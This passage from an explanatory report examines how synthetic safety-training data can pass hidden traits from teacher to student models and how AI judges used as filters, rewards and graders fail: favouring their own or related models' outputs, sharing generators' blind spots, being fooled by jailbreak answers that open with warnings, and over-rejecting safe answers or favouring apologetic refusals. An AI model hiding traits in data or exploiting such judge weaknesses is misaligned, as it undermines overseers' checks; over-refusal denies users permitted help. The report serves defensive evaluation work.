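| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, two different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Feng and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained student models on a million lists generated by a Qwen teacher with the trait of favoring cats. Qwen students named cats in 57% to 80% of their answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

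STAR-1 is also small, but its records contain long passages of reasoning, and phantom transfer through ordinary text reaches other model families. The models trained on STAR-1 had already trained on R1's reasoning, which might make them more receptive to R1's signals. A different base model therefore probably reduces the risk without removing it.

In PolicyAlign the teacher and student are the same model. The teacher has no separate training, so it has few traits that the student lacks, even though using the same model looks like the worst case. Any new traits would have to come from the policy in the teacher's prompt. For example, a policy that constantly cites American institutions might make the student favour them in answers unrelated to safety.

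Because PolicyAlign trains on the teacher's token probabilities, it could pass on such a side effect efficiently. Tang and colleagues also tested this kind of training. Their student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and a program screened out any that mentioned the target animal. The student still acquired the teacher's preference, partly because the teacher gave animal words slightly higher probabilities even where neither model wrote them. Training on a few hundred different texts produced about 90% of the effect of training on 20,000. With this method, using a different base model did not consistently prevent the transfer.

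### Which checks follow?

Reading the records still catches visible bias and some of the faint clues, but developers also need to test the trained student. They can compare it with a second student trained on the same prompts, with answers the same generator wrote without the policy. If only the first student changes its opinions on unrelated subjects, the policy is the likely cause. To look for bias inherited from the generator itself, developers would need to train the second student on answers from a different generator.

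The tests should be run both with the system prompt that customers will get and without a system prompt. They should also include open-ended requests, because Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word but mentioned the acquired animal in everyday answers.

A trait may not show up in sampled answers early in training. In one of Feng's training runs, the student almost never named cats for the first thousand steps, although its probability of doing so rose steadily. The usual sampling settings exclude unlikely words, so the change didn't appear in the answers until it was large. In a safety test, a developer could instead compare the probability that an answer begins with "I'm sorry" across prompts that differ only in the group they mention.

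Developers should repeat these tests when they change the training settings, even if the data stays the same. A dataset that seems harmless with full fine-tuning may transfer a preference when the student is trained with a low-rank adapter. Blank and colleagues found that preferences for rabbits and frogs didn't transfer to their Qwen students, but Feng and colleagues got both to transfer strongly to the same model with a rank-1 adapter and a higher learning rate.

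All these tests depend on someone suspecting a particular trait. Newer methods try to recover the trait from the data. SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searches for a prompt that reflects the trait hidden in a dataset. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased a teacher model by adding a vector to its activations, then recovered a very similar vector from the data the teacher wrote. A developer could add a recovered vector to an ordinary model and check its answers for opinions that nobody had thought to test for.

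## Can an AI judge catch the generator's mistakes?

Checks on generated data and tests of the trained student both usually rely on a model to read the text. A judge can replace people in three places: filtering the records, giving rewards during reinforcement learning, and scoring the finished student. Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, for several of these jobs:

| Work | Filter | Reward | Final score |
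|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | GPT-4o | None | Llama Guard |
| MSR-Align | GPT-4o | None | GPT-4V |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Llama Guard | Llama Guard | Llama Guard |

Pathmanathan and Huang chose Llama Guard partly because it is open and cheap to run many times. But nothing in the process would reveal Llama Guard's mistakes. If it wrongly accepted answers that open with a warning and then give harmful instructions, it would keep these answers in the training data, reward the student for writing more of them, and count them as safe in the final test. The reported safety rate could rise while the student became more dangerous.

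### When the judge shares the generator's blind spots

Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated records are flawed. An independent judge catches 80% of all flaws. A judge related to the generator can't recognise half of them, perhaps because both models misread the same rule, and catches 80% of the rest. If neither judge rejects any good records, the results are:

| Judge | Records removed | Records kept | Flaws left | Share of kept data |
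|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80 | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Shares the blind spots | 40 | 960 | 60 | 6.3% |

If there are F flaws, the judge can't recognise a share b of them, and it catches a share c of the rest, then F × (1 − c × (1 − b)) flaws remain.

The related judge leaves three times as many flaws and rejects half as many records, so a developer who looked only at the rejection rate would think its dataset was cleaner. Running the same judge again wouldn't help much, because it can't detect 50 of the remaining 60 flaws.

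If those 50 flaws come from one misread rule, they may also do more damage than scattered mistakes, because they all train the student toward the same behavior, as the contrary examples did in Baines and colleagues' experiments.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge may give its own answers the highest scores because they are the best. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares each score with a separate "gold" judgement of the answer's quality.

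*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how different judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have been responding mostly to the text.

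Other studies find less consistent results. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers even after an adjustment for quality. Two weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine were biased against them.

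A judge may also favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers. No judge saw its own answers. Counting ties as half, the Qwen judge gave answers from other Qwen models 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave the same answers 54.4%. All four families showed such a gap, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Adjusting for human opinions of the answers didn't shrink the effect.

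Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, each word or word piece in those answers was about twice as predictable to the judge as in other families' answers, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference.

They also found that swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' choice in 55.4% of cases, which is a larger problem. The second stage of Constitutional AI depends on choices like these, so anyone using such a method should have the judge compare each pair in both orders. The four families date from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent.

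### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a student model trained on the judge's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a small Mistral model and a Qwen model on each set of answers. The same three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against one another on two sets of general questions.

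For two generators, A and B, the leakage score starts with how often each judge prefers A's student:

Excess for A = (win rate from judge A − average of A's and B's win rates) / that average

The score averages this with the same calculation for B. For example, if judge A gives its own student 60% of wins and judge B gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and A's figure exceeds it by 10 points, or 20% of the average. When both judges favor their own students by the same amount, as they do here, the score equals the gap between the two win rates.

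The size of the effect depends on the pair of models. GPT-4o and Gemini scored 23.6% with the Mistral students and 27.9% with the Qwen students, while Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%, respectively. GPT-4o and Llama scored close to zero, perhaps because they judge answers similarly.

Li, Sun and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the generator, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

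| Relation between judge and generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The third row is probably closest to MSR-Align, if GPT-4o was its generator. A gap of about 9 points is much smaller than MSR-Align's average lead of 29 points over BeaverTails-V, so leakage alone probably doesn't explain that lead. But general preferences and safety verdicts are different measures, and nobody has repeated the experiment on safety data.

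A model seems to pass its preferences on to students less strongly when it only chooses between answers than when it writes them. When the generators picked the better of two existing answers and the students trained on those choices, the score was 5.2%. This is somewhat reassuring about filters, which also select text that another model wrote.

The judges couldn't tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students had evidently picked up recognisable habits. In a later version of the test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with one definite answer, such as maths problems. That is a problem for safety, where many answers are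 a matter of opinion.

### How often do judges agree with people?

Raw agreement can be misleading when most answers are safe. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a judge and a person each call 90% of answers safe, they would agree on 82% of answers by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.5.

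Recent judges do well on clear yes-or-no questions. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a Claude judge and a person who hadn't seen its verdicts. Both judged whether answers gave harmful help, using a sample of 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports 0.81 to 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe labels in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi.

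AI judges agree less with human annotators when the labels allow for ambiguous answers. *IndicSafe* used GPT-4o to sort answers in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. GPT-4o's kappa with human annotators was 0.64, close to the annotators' 0.67 with each other. Giving partial credit for near misses raised GPT-4o's kappa to 0.67, so some of the disagreement came from borderline answers.

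People can disagree even more. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked parents whether models' answers about risks to children were acceptable. When a second parent labelled the answers to 30 prompts, the two agreed 78% of the time (kappa 0.525), so no judge could have matched both parents on every answer.

How often an AI judge disagrees with people can vary by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies that compared one judge with human annotators in ten languages. The judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. In four other languages, it disagreed on 5% or less. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the variation may reflect individual annotators'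 standards.

The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. In one example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked whether they could run a DNA test on it. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this because of the warning, but the annotator thought the detail encouraged the user. Someone else might side with the judge, since the advice was fairly general. The same question would arise in a training dataset if its policy didn't specify how much detail a warning can excuse.

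Professional advice is another weak area. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers written by GPT-4o mini. The judges were fairly close on violence and similar harms. On automated decisions and advice in fields such as finance, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe, reasoning that a model shouldn't give such advice. GPT-4o mini gave all of its own answers in this area the same verdict. The study had no human labels, so it shows that verdicts depend on the choice of judge but can't show which judge was right.

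Judges perform worst on jailbreaks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four specialised safety judges did little better than chance at matching human labels. The test was unusually hard because it used only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded obvious refusals, so these judges may still be useful on ordinary data. But the result shows what can happen when an attacker, or a training algorithm, tries many answers until one gets the desired verdict. Some attacks appeared successful mainly because they found answers that the judge misclassified.

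### What does a perfect score select?

STAR-1 and MSR-Align kept only records with full marks. Xia and colleagues say that this removes vague refusals, reasoning that strays from the policy, and descriptions that don't fit the image. It probably does, and STAR-1's comparison with records that had middling scores suggests that the filtering is worth the effort.

A strict filter also selects records that the judge has overrated. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records deserve full marks, and the judge gives full marks to 80% of those 50 and to 2% of the other 950. It keeps 40 deserving records and 19 undeserving ones, or about 6% of the total, as in STAR-1. Almost a third of the records kept wouldn't deserve full marks, even though the judge rarely overrates a record.

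A filter that requires a 10 on all three criteria is most likely to remove hard cases. Suppose a clear-cut record has a 90% chance of a 10 on each criterion, and a borderline record has a 50% chance. If the scores are independent, the clear-cut record passes 73% of the time (0.9³) and the borderline record passes 12.5% of the time (0.5³). In this invented example, borderline records that made up 20% of the data before filtering would make up about 4% afterwards. Real scores are unlikely to be fully independent, but the share of borderline records should still fall. The remaining data would then give a student model few examples of requests that call for partial help.

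The filter can also reward style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites an earlier finding that adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge with this weakness would favour apologetic refusals over helpful answers that were equally safe. The comparison of STAR-1's high-scoring and middling records measured safety and reasoning but not over-refusal, so it wouldn't have revealed this bias.

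Some judges reject a lot of good material. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge with a human annotator on 855 answers from AI agents with memory:

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Person: unsafe | 175 | 2 |
| Person: safe | 112 | 566 |

As a filter, this judge would keep 568 answers, only two of them unsafe. But it would also remove 287 answers, 112 of them safe. Developers can check for this by reading a sample of the rejected answers, which takes little effort and might recover some of the difficult examples.

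### Will a different judge or a panel help?

The easiest remedy is to use a judge from another model family, as Vij and colleagues did to avoid family bias. The leakage scores suggest that even a judge less closely related to the generator helps. But a judge from another family can't catch mistakes that most models make, such as misreading the caffeine video in the study of content moderators.

A panel of judges seems like the obvious next step, but it adds less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors and k is the number of judges, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

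k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member was more accurate than the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so even a unanimous verdict can be wrong.

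These weren't safety questions, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found cases where nearly all the safety judges agreed with one another and disagreed with people. A panel with one judge from each family can still balance out family favouritism. But in the example with 1,000 records, a panel that shared the generator's blind spots would leave at least 50 flaws, while one independent judge would leave 20.

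Adjusting a judge with human labels has better support. Li, Sun and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already compared, including answers from GPT-4's student models. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student than wrongly preferred the other model. Instructions to reduce the bias didn't help (the gap went from 17.8 to 18.3 points), but correcting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

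### How many records should people read?

A human audit of a random sample can find flaws that every available model misses, as long as people can recognise them. The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a dataset of N records, an expected flaw rate p and a margin of error e, the usual formula for 95% confidence is:

n₀ = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

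The second line reduces the sample because the dataset is finite. For 1,000 records and an expected flaw rate of 5%, this gives:

| Margin of error | Records to read | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 169 | 6 hours |
| ±2 points | 314 | 10 hours |
| ±1 point | 647 | 22 hours |

The middle row is a sensible choice for a dataset like STAR-1. A sample of 314 records would contain about 7 flaws if the true rate were 2.2% and about 20 if it were 6.3%, so it would usually be large enough to distinguish the two judges in the earlier example. A dataset of 40,000 records would need a sample of only 451 for the same precision.

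Auditing a fixed percentage is a mistake because it can leave too small a sample in a small dataset. *IndicSafe* checked 5% of its 60,000 answers, which gave an ample sample of 3,000. In a dataset of 1,000 records, 5% is only 50, and if 50 of the 1,000 were flawed, an audit of that size would have a 7% chance of missing them all.

For rare but serious flaws, developers may only want to know whether a dataset contains any. If 1% of the records in a large dataset are flawed, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A small dataset with the same share of flawed records needs a slightly smaller sample. For N records of which D are flawed, the sample size is roughly N × (1 − 0.05^(1/D)), or about 260 when ten of 1,000 records are flawed.

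The auditors shouldn't see the judge's scores, which might influence them. Two people should read some of the same records, because the estimate would be much less certain if they agreed as little as the parents in CAREBench did. *IndicSafe* also spread its sample across languages and categories of harm, which keeps common categories from crowding out rare ones. Vij and colleagues recommend that judges flag borderline cases for people to review. This is a good way to find difficult records, but the flagged records have to be counted separately from the random sample, or the flaw rate will look too high.

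### Tests that people write and grade

An audit finds flaws in the data, but it can't show what the student model learned from them. To test that, developers need prompts that people wrote and kept out of the training data, such as those in XSTest. These prompts can expose dangers that the generator's prompts missed. If a model grades the answers, though, the results are again subject to that model's biases.

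Li, Sun and colleagues compared two public rankings: AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge, and LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which they count as students of GPT-4, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. This is only weak evidence of leakage in practice, because it comes from three models.

People don't have to grade every answer. They can label a sample and use it to correct the judge's total, an approach that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops further. If t is the share of safe answers that the judge calls safe, and f is the share of unsafe answers that it wrongly calls safe, the simplest correction is:

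True safety rate = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge reports a safety rate of 95%, and human labels show that it marks 99% of safe answers (t) and 50% of unsafe answers (f) as safe. The corrected rate is 0.45 / 0.49, or about 92%, so the student gives unsafe answers about 8% of the time instead of 5%. The labeled sample has to include enough unsafe answers to measure f. Each student should also get new labels, because error rates measured on one student may be wrong for the next. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same judge's accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answers.
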